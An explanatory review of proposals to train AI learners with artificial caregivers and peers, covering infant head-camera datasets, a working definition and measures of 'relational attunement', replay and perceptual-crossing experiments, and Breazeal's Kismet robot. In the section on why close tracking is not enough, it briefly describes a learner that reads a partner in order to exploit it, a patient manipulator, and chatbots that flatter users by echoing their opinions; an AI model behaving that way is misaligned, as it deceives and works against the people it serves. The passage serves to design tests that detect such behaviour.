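# Training AI with artificial caregivers and peers

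## Why train AI with social partners rather than labelled pictures

Most AI systems learn from recorded material, such as photographs with labels or captions, web text and video, which stays the same whatever the system does. Some researchers in machine learning, robotics and developmental psychology propose also giving the system being trained (the learner) a social partner. The partner may be an artificial caregiver, a program or simulated body that knows more than the learner and responds to it in ways that help it learn. It may also be a peer, another agent in the same environment that has no teaching role. The proposal is modelled on human infants, who learn among people who respond to them.

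A system can learn the word "ball" from enough labelled pictures of balls, but a picture of a person pointing at a ball doesn't show what she wants. She may want the learner to fetch it, look at it, name it, or avoid tripping over it, and the picture would be the same in each case. What she wants depends on what the two of them were just doing. One way for the learner to check its guess is to act on it and observe what she does next, which it can't do with a photograph.

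### Turing's child machine and some basic terms

Alan Turing's imitation game tests whether a computer can pass for a person in written conversation. In the paper that described the game, Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers might write a good enough program in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed simulating a child's mind and then teaching it. He assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

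Turing proposed training the simplest child machines with rewards and punishments. A punishment makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward makes it more likely. He noted that a teacher with no other channel can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments she gives. Each signal carries at most one bit, so picking out one word from a vocabulary of a thousand takes about ten signals. Turing therefore wanted additional "unemotional" channels, such as orders in a symbolic language. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can work wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

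Reinforcement learning works on the same principle as his rewards and punishments. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a character in a simulated room. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, by which it chooses its next action, and reward is the number it receives afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that lead to more reward. Training searches for the policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Some agents also have a world model, which predicts the next observation from past observations and actions. An agent can do all of this alone, by trial and error. In social learning, it learns from the behaviour or responses of other agents, for example by copying them.

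### How far recordings go

Head-camera video of infants is a good test of learning without a partner, because it records some of what a child sees and hears but doesn't let a model act as the child could. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of such video from one child aged 6 to 25 months. The video covers about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period and contains 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

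One half of the network turns a video frame into a vector, and the other half turns an utterance into a vector of the same length. Training raises the similarity of the two vectors when the frame and utterance occurred together and lowers it when they did not. Contrastive objectives like this one commonly use the loss −log[exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ)], where s(i,j) is the cosine similarity between frame i and utterance j, and τ is a scaling constant. The loss is small when each frame resembles its own utterance more than the other utterances in the batch. The network learns to match the word "ball" to the object without labels, because the two occur together often enough.

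Vong and colleagues tested the network by giving it a word and four frames from the same child's recordings. Its answer was the frame whose vector was most similar to the word's. Over 22 concepts it was right 61.6% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. A copy trained on shuffled pairs of frames and utterances scored 26.7%, so the network's accuracy depended on the correct pairing. CLIP, a network of the same general type trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, scored 66.7%. The child-trained network did much worse on unfamiliar pictures. On 64 kinds of object, each photographed alone on a white background, it scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%.

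People around this child said "hand" mostly while the child was playing with sand, and the network wrongly attached the word to the sand. A pointing finger might have prevented this error, but so might a more varied set of videos. Vong and colleagues concluded that gestures and other social cues could improve word learning but are not essential for real progress on it. They also conceded that the child's own actions, attention and social engagement partly support the result. The child wore the camera and presumably turned towards things that people were talking about, which would have shaped the footage.

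A larger attempt has had worse results. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) used BabyView, a collection of head-camera recordings from 31 children. The release they used has 863 hours of video and 673 hours of speech, about fourteen times the footage that Vong and colleagues had. They first measured how well the speech matches the video. An existing model scored the similarity of each utterance to the frame beside it, then scored the pairs again after they were randomly shuffled. The measure is the distance between the two sets of scores (the Jensen–Shannon divergence), which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1. By this measure, little of the speech near an infant describes what the camera shows at that moment.

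They then trained two standard kinds of vision-language model, one contrastive and one that generates captions, on several collections of roughly equal size. Their test has about 3,700 trials in ten tasks, two on nouns and adjectives and eight on grammar. It uses words from each model's own training vocabulary, and guessing would score 50%.

| Training material | Match of sight and speech (0 to 1) | Contrastive model | Caption-generating model |
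|---|---|---|---|
| Infant head-camera video (BabyView) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adult head-camera video | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

To test whether the mismatch caused the low scores, Lin and colleagues scrambled the photographs' captions in steps. The contrastive model's score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, 64.6% and 61.2% as they scrambled a quarter, a half and three quarters of the captions, and to 48.8% when they scrambled them all. Mismatch therefore lowers scores, but a model with only one caption in four correctly matched still scored far higher than the model trained on infants' video. Either useful pairings are much rarer than one in four in BabyView, or something else about the footage, such as its blur or narrow range of scenes, also lowers scores.

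Guessing alone would score 25% on the test where the 2024 network got 61.6% and 50% on the test where the BabyView contrastive model got 53.6%, so the lower figure doesn't show that more data made things worse. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, the 2024 network scores about 49 on frames from the child's own world and 13 on the white-background objects, and the BabyView model scores about 7 on nouns and adjectives. The tests also differ in their words and pictures, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 2024 result depended a good deal on familiar surroundings.

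Lin and colleagues hypothesize five possible remedies. One is to use social cues, which are gaze, pointing and joint attention. In joint attention, two agents attend to the same thing and at least one follows the other's gaze, gesture or words. The other remedies are finer matching between parts of an image and parts of a sentence, memory over longer stretches, links between words and actions, and training objectives that tolerate mismatch.

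### The case for a partner

Several groups want to train AI with a partner it can interact with, and not only with video of social interaction. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) base their case on the work of two developmental psychologists, Michael Tomasello and Jerome Bruner. They take from Tomasello the view that infants begin to share goals and attention with a partner at around nine months, and that this lets them understand pointing. If two people are looking for a ball and one points to a cupboard, the other infers that the ball may be inside because she asks herself what her partner intends her to think. In one experiment they describe, an adult hid a toy in one of two boxes and pointed to the right one, and 14-month-olds used the gesture to find it. They take from Bruner the idea that children acquire language within familiar routines such as peek-a-boo,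 and that caregivers provide scaffolding, which means they make a task easier at first and withdraw their help as the child improves.

They also argue that a partner is more than a complicated object. A learner can get help from a person, much as it can walk on a flat surface, but whether the help comes may depend on the person's mood and knowledge and on the learner's manners. They suspect that training for such encounters needs different methods from training to move blocks, and they have built simulated rooms with scripted partners to study the question.

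Bolotta and Dumas (2021), in *Social Neuro AI*, criticise AI research for treating intelligence as the achievement of a solitary thinker, and they call social interaction the field's "dark matter". Their evidence comes largely from animals. Bumblebees land more often on flowers they have seen other bees choose. Red squirrels open hickory nuts more readily after watching an experienced squirrel. In one study, most chimpanzees learned a new way of getting food when their group contained a trained expert, and none did in a group without one. Bolotta and Dumas also caution that indiscriminate copying rarely helps, which matters when designing a learner. Animals tend to copy when a task is hard or when they are uncertain.

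Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, divide abilities into innate, self-developed and socially developed, and hold that future systems will need all three. In their example, a toddler sees his father at a closet door with his arms full of parcels, leaves his blocks and opens the door. To do the same, an artificial agent would have to recognise that the man has a plan, that the plan will fail if he frees a hand, and that it could help. Stefik and Price admit that AI built along developmental lines had not fully reached the level of a two-year-old who does not yet speak fluently. They mention only in a footnote that "robot nannies" and "robot teachers" might cut the cost of raising such machines.

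These writings mix three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

One argument for social partners is that they reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Bolotta and Dumas note that an animal that learns from others avoids some of the time, energy and exposure to predators that trial and error requires. Artificial agents would save on practice runs, since groups of agents in reinforcement learning usually need millions of interactions. Bolotta and Dumas cite experiments in which agents rewarded for coordinating their attention had less exploring to do. In a 2025 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI*, the developmental psychologist Laura Schulz compared the data behind GPT-4 to the population of Tokyo, and a child's data to the audience in one room. Children may not need less data because of the people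 around them, since they also have evolved brains, bodies and a good deal of curiosity. A caregiver that already knows the answers is also a store of data that someone had to build or train, so a fair comparison would include the data and effort that went into it.

Another claim is that social partners teach things that recordings leave out. In video from a camera worn by a child, adults respond to that child and never to the AI learning from the video. The AI cannot ask a question, or fetch the wrong toy and learn of its mistake from the adult's reaction. Recordings do contain many exchanges between other people, and an AI might learn much about pointing by predicting what happens next in them. But they don't include responses to the AI's own mistakes, and only experiments can show how much those responses help.

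The last claim is that partners shape values. Kovač and colleagues expect that robots able to learn human values and moral norms will work within them, and Stefik and Price fault today's mainstream systems for lacking "social alignment". Both describe this as a future possibility. This claim is also separate from the other two, since a learner could become very good at telling what a person wants and still have no tendency to help them.

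### Doing without the partner

The simplest alternative to social partners is scale. An off-the-shelf model trained on web-scale data gets 98.7% of the noun and adjective trials right on a test where the BabyView models did poorly, so a learner with enough captioned pictures can learn names without anyone to talk to. For naming, then, the argument for partners can only be that they make learning more efficient. Bolotta and Dumas acknowledge rival schools of thought that expect scale, or any reward in a rich enough environment, to produce general intelligence too.

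Another approach is to clean up the data. *BabyVLM* (2025) supplements a filtered set of head-camera recordings with synthetic material written and selected to resemble what infants see and hear. Its successor, *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), starts with 478 hours of video from three infants and keeps 138. The discarded clips include those whose speech matches the picture too poorly. This filtering resembles part of what a caregiver does, since a helpful adult names things while the child is looking at them.

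The most serious challenge comes from better architecture. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network at Stanford on the same BabyView release, which they count as 868 hours. The network receives one whole video frame and 10% of the patches of a second frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one. To predict well, the network must get what things look like from the first frame and how they move from the few patches of the second.

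The researchers then query the trained network by making small edits. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shift one patch of it, compare the predictions with and without the shift, and mark the pixels that move with the patch. This needs no labelled examples. Aw and colleagues call the system a world model because it predicts the effects of such edits, which stand in for actions, though the learner itself never acts.

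After training this way on infants' video, the network scored above 90% at judging which of two points is farther away, and close to 100% on most parts of a short test of how objects move when a hand pushes or lifts them. It was competitive with systems trained on labels at tracking motion in real video. A version trained on 132 hours of one child's recordings did about as well on most tasks. V-JEPA 2, an established video model, did clearly worse on the physical test when trained only on BabyView. The method was therefore a large part of the problem for physical vision, and the near-chance word scores don't prove that infants' video holds too little information.

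Learning words may be different. Aw and colleagues say their work leaves open how named categories of objects and activities arise. The hand in their physics test follows a trajectory, but the network doesn't have to work out its purpose. Built-in structure might help with inferring purposes too. The MIT article reports that a group led by Vikash Mansinghka reached a 98% success rate on tasks based on infant development, using a system that infers agents' goals partly from a built-in model of how they plan.

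Lin and colleagues have turned the question about words into a public contest. Entrants may train only on BabyView and can't use a pretrained image encoder. They succeed if they close a meaningful part of the gap to web-scale models without making the vision or language parts worse. A winner would show that a passive learner with no live partner can get from such footage much of what today's models miss. The contest opened in May 2026 with two baselines, which scored 53.6% and 50.5%.

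## Defining relational attunement and testing for it

A learner with a live partner can ignore it. In a simulated room, the learner might finish every task by trial and error while the caregiver points and talks, and its score wouldn't show this. Builders therefore need to check whether the learner's behaviour depends on the partner, and whether the partner gains anything from that behaviour. "Relational attunement" is a convenient name for these two properties. The phrase has no settled technical meaning or agreed measure in machine learning, so any definition must be provisional. The best material for one comes from research on infants and caregivers.

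### Attunement between caregivers and infants

The word "attunement" comes from the psychiatrist Daniel Stern, who wrote in *The Sense of a Subjective Self* (1985) of "affect attunement", in which a caregiver shares an infant's feeling without simply copying what the infant does. If a baby's voice rises with excitement, for example, her father may rock his body in the same rising rhythm. The idea is well known, but *Affect Attunement in Early Adult-Infant Interactions*, a review, found few studies of it, most of them observations of mothers playing with infants in their first year.

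The psychologist Mary Ainsworth, better known for her work on attachment styles, rated caregivers on sensitivity. A sensitive caregiver notices an infant's signals, reads them correctly, and responds promptly and appropriately. A caregiver may do some of these things but not others. For example, a father may hear crying at once but offer milk to a baby who is tired.

*Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes Edward Tronick's still-face experiment, which shows how infants react when a caregiver stops responding. A mother plays with her infant as usual, then looks at the infant with a neutral expression without talking or touching, and then goes back to normal play. From two months of age, infants reliably pay less attention and show less positive emotion while her face is still, which suggests that they expect her to respond.

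Tronick also argued that mothers and infants are often out of step in ordinary play, and that how they get back into step matters more. A mother might tickle a baby who has had enough, see him turn away, and wait until he looks at her again.

Most of this work describes good behaviour in the adult, but an AI learner takes the infant's place. *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* (Thomas, Steele and colleagues, 2025) describes caregiving as asymmetric and altruistic, meaning that the more capable person works for the other's interests without expecting the same in return. A learner that can barely cross a room can't care for its caregiver in this way, but it can take its turn in a game or hand over something the caregiver is reaching for.

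### The working definition

A learner is relationally attuned to a partner to the extent that it adjusts its behaviour as the partner's state changes, acts in ways that serve the partner or their shared activity, and recovers after a mismatch. The partner's state is what the partner is attending to, trying to do or, if the partner is a person, feeling. An artificial caregiver's state may be a few variables in a program, such as which object the caregiver is looking for.

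Suppose an artificial caregiver is looking for a red cup. The learner is sensitive to the caregiver's state if it behaves differently during the search than at other times. Its behaviour fits that state if it helps the caregiver, for example by bringing the red cup. If it brings a blue cup and the caregiver shakes its head, the learner repairs the mismatch by using that response to correct its behaviour. It might put the blue cup down and follow the caregiver's gaze to the red one.

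Together, sensitivity and fit cover roughly what Ainsworth looked for in caregivers, and repair comes from Tronick. The idea that a good response need not look like the behaviour it answers comes from Stern. None of them proposed this combination or meant their ideas for machines.

The definition concerns only behaviour. Thomas and colleagues contrast an infant who has merely learned that screaming predicts relief with one who understands that her mother responds because she cares. Either kind of learner would count as attuned if it behaved suitably. This makes attunement testable, but it leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by the word.

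### Measuring who responds to whom

Dependence is the easiest part to measure. Contingency is the degree to which one partner's response depends on what the other has just done:

contingency = P(response | act) − P(response | no act)

In an invented record of 1,000 time steps, the learner acts in 100, for instance by babbling, and the caregiver responds after 80 of those acts. The caregiver also responds in 90 of the other 900 steps. The contingency is 80/100 − 90/900, or 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

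Mutual information measures the same relation in bits. The caregiver responds in 170 of the 1,000 steps, so an observer who knows only this has 0.658 bits of uncertainty about whether it will respond in a given step. Knowing whether the learner acted reduces the average uncertainty to 0.494 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.16 bits. A caregiver that responds in 80% of steps whether or not the learner acts scores zero on both measures, although it responds far more often.

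Unlike contingency, mutual information depends on how often the learner acts. If the learner acted in 500 steps and the caregiver's two probabilities stayed at 0.8 and 0.1, the contingency would still be 0.7 but the mutual information would rise to about 0.40 bits. Mutual information also has no sign, so a caregiver that falls silent whenever the learner babbles can score as well as one that answers. But it can handle many kinds of act and response at once.

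In this example both numbers describe the caregiver. They show that the caregiver follows the learner, and a learner can have a very responsive caregiver and pay it no attention. To measure the learner's sensitivity, the builder has to reverse the calculation and ask how the learner's action depends on the partner's state:

sensitivity = P(learner acts | partner in state s) − P(learner acts | partner not in state s)

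Suppose the caregiver was looking for something in 200 of the same 1,000 steps. If 20 of the learner's 100 acts fell in those 200 steps and 80 in the other 800, the learner acted in 10% of steps whether or not the caregiver was looking for something. Its sensitivity is therefore zero, even though the caregiver's contingency is 0.7. If 60 of the acts had fallen in the 200 steps and 40 in the other 800, its sensitivity would be 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25.

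Two partners can also appear to follow each other when each is only keeping its own rhythm. Infant researchers face the same problem. In *A Systems View of Mother–Infant Face-to-Face Communication*, Beebe, Messinger and colleagues (2016) coded video of mothers and four-month-olds second by second for attention, emotion, orientation and touch, then analysed each partner's behaviour in relation to both that partner's own earlier behaviour and the other's. For a learner, the corresponding measure is the conditional mutual information I(Lₜ ; Pₜ₋₁ | Lₜ₋₁), where L is the learner's action and P is the partner's state. It measures how much knowing the partner's last state reduces an observer's uncertainty about the learner's next action, when the observer already knows the learner's last action.

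Because the caregiver is a program, its builder can also set its state at random, which psychologists mostly cannot do with human caregivers. For example, the builder could toss a coin to decide when a search begins. If the learner's behaviour still changes with the caregiver's state, no shared rhythm or outside event can explain it.

Training for the highest possible contingency would be a mistake. Bahrick and Watson (1985) noted that a mirror image is almost perfectly contingent on one's own movements, and suggested that infants may use perfect contingency to tell themselves from other people. *Self or (M)other?* describes infants as preferring high but imperfect contingency because it signals social interaction. A caregiver with a contingency of 1.0 would behave like a mirror, and a learner trained with it might be badly prepared for partners who are sometimes busy.

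### Why tracking a partner closely is not enough

People can be sensitive to others in order to exploit them. A pickpocket watches where his victim is looking, and a con artist notices hesitation, so both would score well on sensitivity. Similarly, Thomas and colleagues point out that in human relationships, dominance and caregiving both join a stronger party to a weaker one but differ in whose goals the stronger party's resources serve.

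Fit therefore needs its own measure. If the builder has programmed the partner's goal, one option is to take the rate at which the partner reaches it when the learner is active and subtract the rate when the learner is idle. Suppose the caregiver finds its cup in 50% of episodes with an idle learner. A helpful learner might raise this to 70%, a fit of +0.2. An equally sensitive learner that hides the cup whenever the caregiver comes near might lower it to 20%, a fit of −0.3.

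This comparison can still miss a patient manipulator, since con artists often let their victims win at first. The builder should include long episodes and episodes where the learner can gain at the partner's expense.

What counts as serving the partner is also not always obvious. Thomas and colleagues note that people who care for elderly parents or friends may help them pursue goals the carers think unwise, and that parents disagree about letting babies cry themselves to sleep. A simulated cup search avoids the problem because the partner has only one goal. With a human partner, the builder would have to decide beforehand whether to score what the person asked for or what would be good for them.

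The form of a response may matter as well as its timing. *The functional architecture of mother-infant communication* (Murray, De Pascalis and colleagues, 2016) compares two accounts of how infants become socially expressive in their first two months. On the first, parents need only respond contingently to what the infant does, in whatever form. On the second, infants and parents are prepared to respond in specific ways to particular behaviour. If the second account is right, a caregiver or learner can respond promptly but in the wrong way.

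A test of repair also needs a comparison, because a learner may recover by luck. If the learner has brought the wrong one of four cups, a random choice among the other three will be right a third of the time. The builder can compare how often the learner's next choice is right when the caregiver points and when the caregiver gives no correction. Only the difference between the two rates is evidence that the learner used the correction.

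Attunement resembles emotion recognition and imitation but differs from both. Emotion recognition only requires labeling an emotion, so a program may classify a face as sad with high accuracy and do nothing about it. Attunement doesn't require a label, since a learner may help a frustrated partner without having one for frustration. Imitation depends strongly on what the partner does, but it is often an unsuitable response. For example, crying back at a crying baby doesn't help the baby.

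Imitation is also hard to separate from responsiveness in experiments. *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants* discusses a study of 8-month-olds in which the mother, as the comparison partner, said "Yes, good!" after each of the infant's actions. She didn't repeat the phrase when the infant repeated the action, so her responses didn't follow the infant's rhythm as an imitator's would have. A builder comparing an imitating caregiver with a merely responsive one should match the rhythm of their responses as well as the number.

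A learner that agrees with everything shows no sensitivity, because it agrees as often when its partner is wrong as when its partner is right. Some chatbots flatter more skilfully, by following the user's opinions. They would pass a test of sensitivity but fail on fit whenever the user needed correcting.

### Replaying a mother to her infant

In the still-face experiment, the mother stops responding to her infant, but she also stops moving and talking, which may be unsettling in itself. A 1985 study by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen separated these two changes. They put mothers and infants in different rooms and connected them by live, two-way closed-circuit television. Later they showed the infant a recording of the mother from the live exchange. Her expressions and voice were the same as before, but they no longer depended on what the infant did.

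*Social implications arise in embodied music cognition research* reports that the study's four two-month-old infants looked at their mothers significantly less during the replay. *A Minimal Turing Test* (Barone, Bedia and Gomila, 2020) adds that the infants showed puzzlement and negative emotion.

Four infants is a very small sample, and other researchers raised concerns about the procedure. For example, when a replay follows live play, an infant may have grown tired of the screen. Returning to live images after the replay addresses this, because tiredness alone wouldn't make the infant recover. Reddy, Chisholm and colleagues, in *Facing the perfect contingency*, used this live, replayed, live sequence to show infants their own image. They tested fourteen infants at nine weeks and ten of them again at thirteen weeks, and the infants responded differently to live and replayed images. On some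 measures at nine weeks, responses in the two live periods correlated with each other but not with responses during the replay.

A reaction to lost contingency doesn't prove that an infant, or a learner, recognises a social partner. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* describes an experiment by John Watson in which two-month-olds could make a toy above their crib move by moving their heads. These infants moved their heads more and smiled and cooed at the toy. Infants whose toy moved independently of them did nothing comparable.

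Some psychologists take this as a sign that infants see a responsive object as an agent. In *Contingency Is Not Enough*, Beier and Carey (2013) reported four experiments in which adults and infants of 12 to 13 months watched an unfamiliar object respond contingently to an experimenter. They concluded that the social context, as well as the object's responses, guided whether the observers took it for an intentional agent.

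### Perceptual crossing

In 2009 Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart published a version of the replay idea for adults that used only one kind of touch. Two players in separate rooms each move a cursor along an invisible line whose ends join. A player feels the same touch on the finger whenever their cursor meets the partner's cursor, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copies the partner's movements at a fixed distance. The shadow moves just as a person does, but the partner feels nothing when a player touches it, so the shadow can't respond.

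Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, use "perceptual crossing" to mean any situation in which two acts of perception meet, as when two people catch each other's eye. Their device gives players only one bit of information at any moment, touch or no touch. Players have to learn everything else by moving, and the experimenters can record every movement.

Players in the 2009 experiment had three five-minute sessions and clicked whenever they thought they had met their partner. The first two columns of figures below show their results, as reported in *Perceptual crossing* (Auvray and Rohde, 2012). The third column is the share of clicks divided by the share of contacts. The last column comes from a 2014 experiment with a more cooperative task.

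| What the player met | Share of contacts (2009) | Share of clicks (2009) | Clicks relative to contacts (2009) | Clicks per 100 contacts (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 52.2% | about 66% | 1.3 | 1.17 |
| Partner's shadow | 15.2% | 23.0% | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| Fixed object | 32.7% | 11.0% | 0.3 | 0.20 |

About two thirds of the clicks in the 2009 experiment were correct because players met their partner more often than the shadow. A contact with the partner was no more likely to produce a click than a contact with the shadow, so players could tell moving things from fixed ones but couldn't tell a responsive partner from an unresponsive copy. They met the partner more often because when two searching players touch, both turn back and touch again, whereas when a player touches the shadow, the partner feels nothing and moves on.

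Researchers disagree about what this means, and *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* (Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues, 2016) describes both sides. Interactionists argue that the pair solves the task through the pattern of its joint movement, before either player consciously recognises the other, and that interaction can therefore be part of social understanding. Individualists reply that the judgment still takes place in one person's head, and that players judged poorly, since they also clicked on the shadow. They think interaction only supplies more of the right input.

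The data matter more to a builder than the dispute does. A learner and caregiver may score very well together on a task even if the learner can't tell a responsive partner from a recording, so the builder has to look at what the learner does after each kind of event as well as the joint score.

In a later version, Lenay and Stewart gave each object its own sound and asked players after each trial which sound belonged to which object. Players now identified all three well. Critics objected that a player could do this by noticing which moving object's sound came up most often, so the result doesn't show that players recognised responsiveness itself. An AI learner could use the same shortcut if its partner had a distinctive colour or name.

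In *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* (2014), Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami removed the sounds and made the task cooperative. They told 17 pairs of players to help each other, and allowed each player one click, without feedback, in each of 15 one-minute trials. The players' median accuracy was 92%, and this time a contact with the partner was nearly twice as likely to lead to a click as a contact with the shadow.

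Both players clicked correctly in 131 trials and only one did in 76. When both were right, they often clicked within two seconds of each other, although neither could sense the other's click. They also took turns more in the ten seconds before these joint correct clicks, scoring 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.14 when only one player was right and 0.11 before wrong clicks. After each trial, the players rated how clearly they had felt the other's presence, from 1 to 4. The average was 3.11 when both were right and 2.75 when only one was, no higher than the 2.89 after a wrong click. A follow-up, *The Feeling Is Mutual*, also links clear awareness to mutual recognition and finds no link with one-sided recognition.

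Froese and colleagues interpret this as shared recognition between the two players. Deschamps and colleagues find it hard to believe that two separate judgments would coincide so closely by chance. But an individualist could explain the timing without chance, since two players in the same run of contacts get much the same evidence at the same moments and could reach separate judgments almost together. Long runs of contact may also explain part of the higher click rate. If players wait for several touches in a row before they click, contacts with the partner will lead to more clicks because they come in longer runs.

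Barone and colleagues returned to a design closer to Murray and Trevarthen's, with one partner per round, either live or recorded. The recordings came from earlier rounds in which two people had correctly recognised each other as human. In the first study, 70 adults played 30-second rounds, then said whether their partner was a person or a machine. "Machine" was the correct answer for both a recording and a bot that swung back and forth at a steady rate. Players correctly identified the bot as a machine in 66% to 95% of rounds, depending on whether they could see the cursors, but the recording in only 28% to 40%. They seem to have judged mostly by how irregular the movement was, which doesn't distinguish a recording of a person from a live one.

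In the second study, the researchers dropped the bot and asked 48 new players directly whether their partner was live or recorded. When players could see both cursors, they correctly identified 73% of live partners and 53% of recordings, the latter no better than chance. They mistook the other 47% of recordings for live partners, so they answered "live" 26 percentage points more often when the partner was live. When they had only a sound to mark each contact, they were at chance for both. In rounds where they could see the cursors and felt completely sure, they correctly identified 80% of live partners and 63% of recordings.

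Adults often fail to notice that a partner isn't responding to them, even when they know this is possible. A player who follows a recording and waits for the next contact can have much the same experience as in a live round. To tell a recording from a live partner, the player has to do something unexpected and see whether the partner's behaviour changes.

### Tests to fix before training

A builder should choose the tests, the measures and the results that would count as failure before training begins, because a builder who tries enough measures will find one that makes the learner look attuned. In perceptual crossing, an index of how the distance between players fluctuates looked like a signature of real interaction after an early study found that it was 0.86 for live pairs and 0.29 with a shadow. When Barone and colleagues computed the index, it was almost the same for live and recorded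 partners. In their first study, the similarity of the two players' movements over half a second seemed to predict correct answers (p = 0.03), but it didn't in their second. The same risk applies equally to measures of shared neural dynamics in trained agents.

One way to test attunement is to give the learner an unfamiliar partner, because two agents that train together can develop a private code that works with nobody else. Barone and colleagues describe an experiment in which people always played with the same person and had to tell a live partner from a recording by touch. Four of the ten pairs learned to do it, after tens of trials, by developing their own way of signalling and taking turns. Barone and colleagues therefore changed partners at random. For an AI learner, the new caregiver should differ from the old one in appearance, timing and habits, and the builder should decide how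 many steps the learner may take to adjust.

Another test is to remove a cue. If the caregiver has been looking at an object, pointing at it and naming it, the builder can take away the gaze and measure the learner's sensitivity again. A learner that relied on one surface feature, like the sounds in Lenay and Stewart's version, will lose its sensitivity when that feature is removed. The remaining cues must still carry enough information, though. Adults with intact social abilities fell to chance when they could no longer see the cursors.

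The builder can also have the partner stop responding and then start again, as in the still-face experiment. Infants in that experiment show less interest, but it isn't obvious that a learner should. It would be more useful for the learner to try a few times to get the partner's attention, turn to something else, and come back when the partner responds again. But any sudden change may alter what a learner does, and a learner may also press a broken button several times before giving up, so the builder should run the same test with a machine that has the caregiver's contingency but no goals, such as a lamp that usually lights when the learner babbles. If the learner behaves the same way towards both, it has learned about contingency and perhaps nothing about partners.

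Replay is the strictest of these tests because it keeps the caregiver's behaviour and removes only its dependence on the learner. The builder records a successful episode and plays the caregiver's part back to the learner. If the learner can move around the room, its view will differ from the original, so the builder should choose episodes in which the learner stays in roughly the same place.

When the caregiver is a recording, an attuned learner should react differently to its own failed attempts. If it offers a cup and the recorded caregiver looks straight past it, the learner should try something else or test whether the caregiver responds at all. The learner's sensitivity need not fall, because the recorded caregiver still looks for cups and the learner can still follow its gaze. A learner that behaves identically with live and recorded partners isn't using the partner's responses, even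 if it reads the partner's cues well.

Testers can create conditions between live and recorded partners by delaying a live partner's responses. *Médiations techniques et sentiment de présence* reports that players in perceptual crossing made more errors when the touch came 300 or 600 milliseconds late. Before blaming the learner for a poor result, a builder should measure how much delay it tolerates, because simulated caregivers often take time to compute a reply.

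## Choosing and building the artificial caregiver

Testing for attunement requires a caregiver that the builder can delay, replay or switch off. People are hard to control this way, though they respond to the unexpected better than any program does. The alternatives are to replay a person's recorded movements, write a script, fit a model to recordings of caregivers, or use a language model. All of these give the builder more control but are usually less responsive than a person.

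### Kismet and its human caregivers

Kismet is a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s to get people to care for it. It is about one and a half times the size of an adult's head. Its moving parts include eyebrows, eyelids, ears and lips (Breazeal, 2003, *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*). The robot played the infant, and people could judge what it needed from its face.

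In *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions*, Breazeal (1998) gave the robot four drives. A drive is a number that drifts out of a middle range unless something brings it back. The social drive moves towards "lonely" when nobody is there and towards "asocial" when somebody comes too close or moves too much. The stimulation drive moves between "bored" and "confused" in the same way. The security drive depends on how often the robot's predictions come true, and the fatigue drive grows until the robot sleeps.

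Each drive, emotion and behaviour is a unit that adds up its inputs:

x = w₁i₁ + w₂i₂ + … + wₙiₙ + b

Here the i's are inputs from the cameras or from other units, the w's are weights, and b is a constant. The unit becomes active when x passes a threshold. As the social drive moves towards "lonely", it adds to the activation of a socialising behaviour, but that behaviour can't start until a person engages the robot. Once the behaviour starts, it feeds back into the drive with a negative weight and returns the drive to the middle range.

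Drives also control the robot's expressions. The robot looks interested or happy when a drive is in its middle range, and shows distress when the drive is outside that range. In *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, Breazeal and Scassellati describe a version without the security drive, in which a face that moves too fast produces disgust and an object that moves too fast produces fear. The person can therefore tell what to tone down.

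In one of their runs, the robot had nothing to watch at first and its face showed sadness. When an experimenter gently waved a hand, the stimulation drive returned to its middle range and the robot's expression changed to interest. Large, sweeping waves then made it look increasingly afraid. The experimenter stopped until the look of fear faded, then went back to gentle waves. If nobody intervenes and a drive reaches its extreme, the robot goes to sleep, which resets all its drives.

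Kismet also backs away from objects that are too close for its cameras. Breazeal told MIT News that this helps the cameras somewhat, but can have a greater effect by prompting the person to back away too.

In these runs, a person and a robot regulated each other, but the experimenter presumably knew what each expression meant. Breazeal's 2003 paper reports tests with people who were new to the robot. In the 1998 tests, the person's input came from on-screen sliders, not the cameras.

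The runs also showed that giving a learner a need for company carries a risk, because the learner can satisfy that need with anything its detector accepts. Kismet's face detector accepted a plush cow as a face, so the cow satisfied the robot's social drive until the experimenter turned the cow's back to the camera.

### Contingency, contiguity and a robot's first words

These early versions of Kismet didn't learn from the care they received. In *The Role of the Caregiver's Responsiveness in Affect-Grounded Language Learning* (Lemhaouri, Cohen and Cañamero, 2022), a simulated humanoid robot called Reachy had similar needs and learned words for them.

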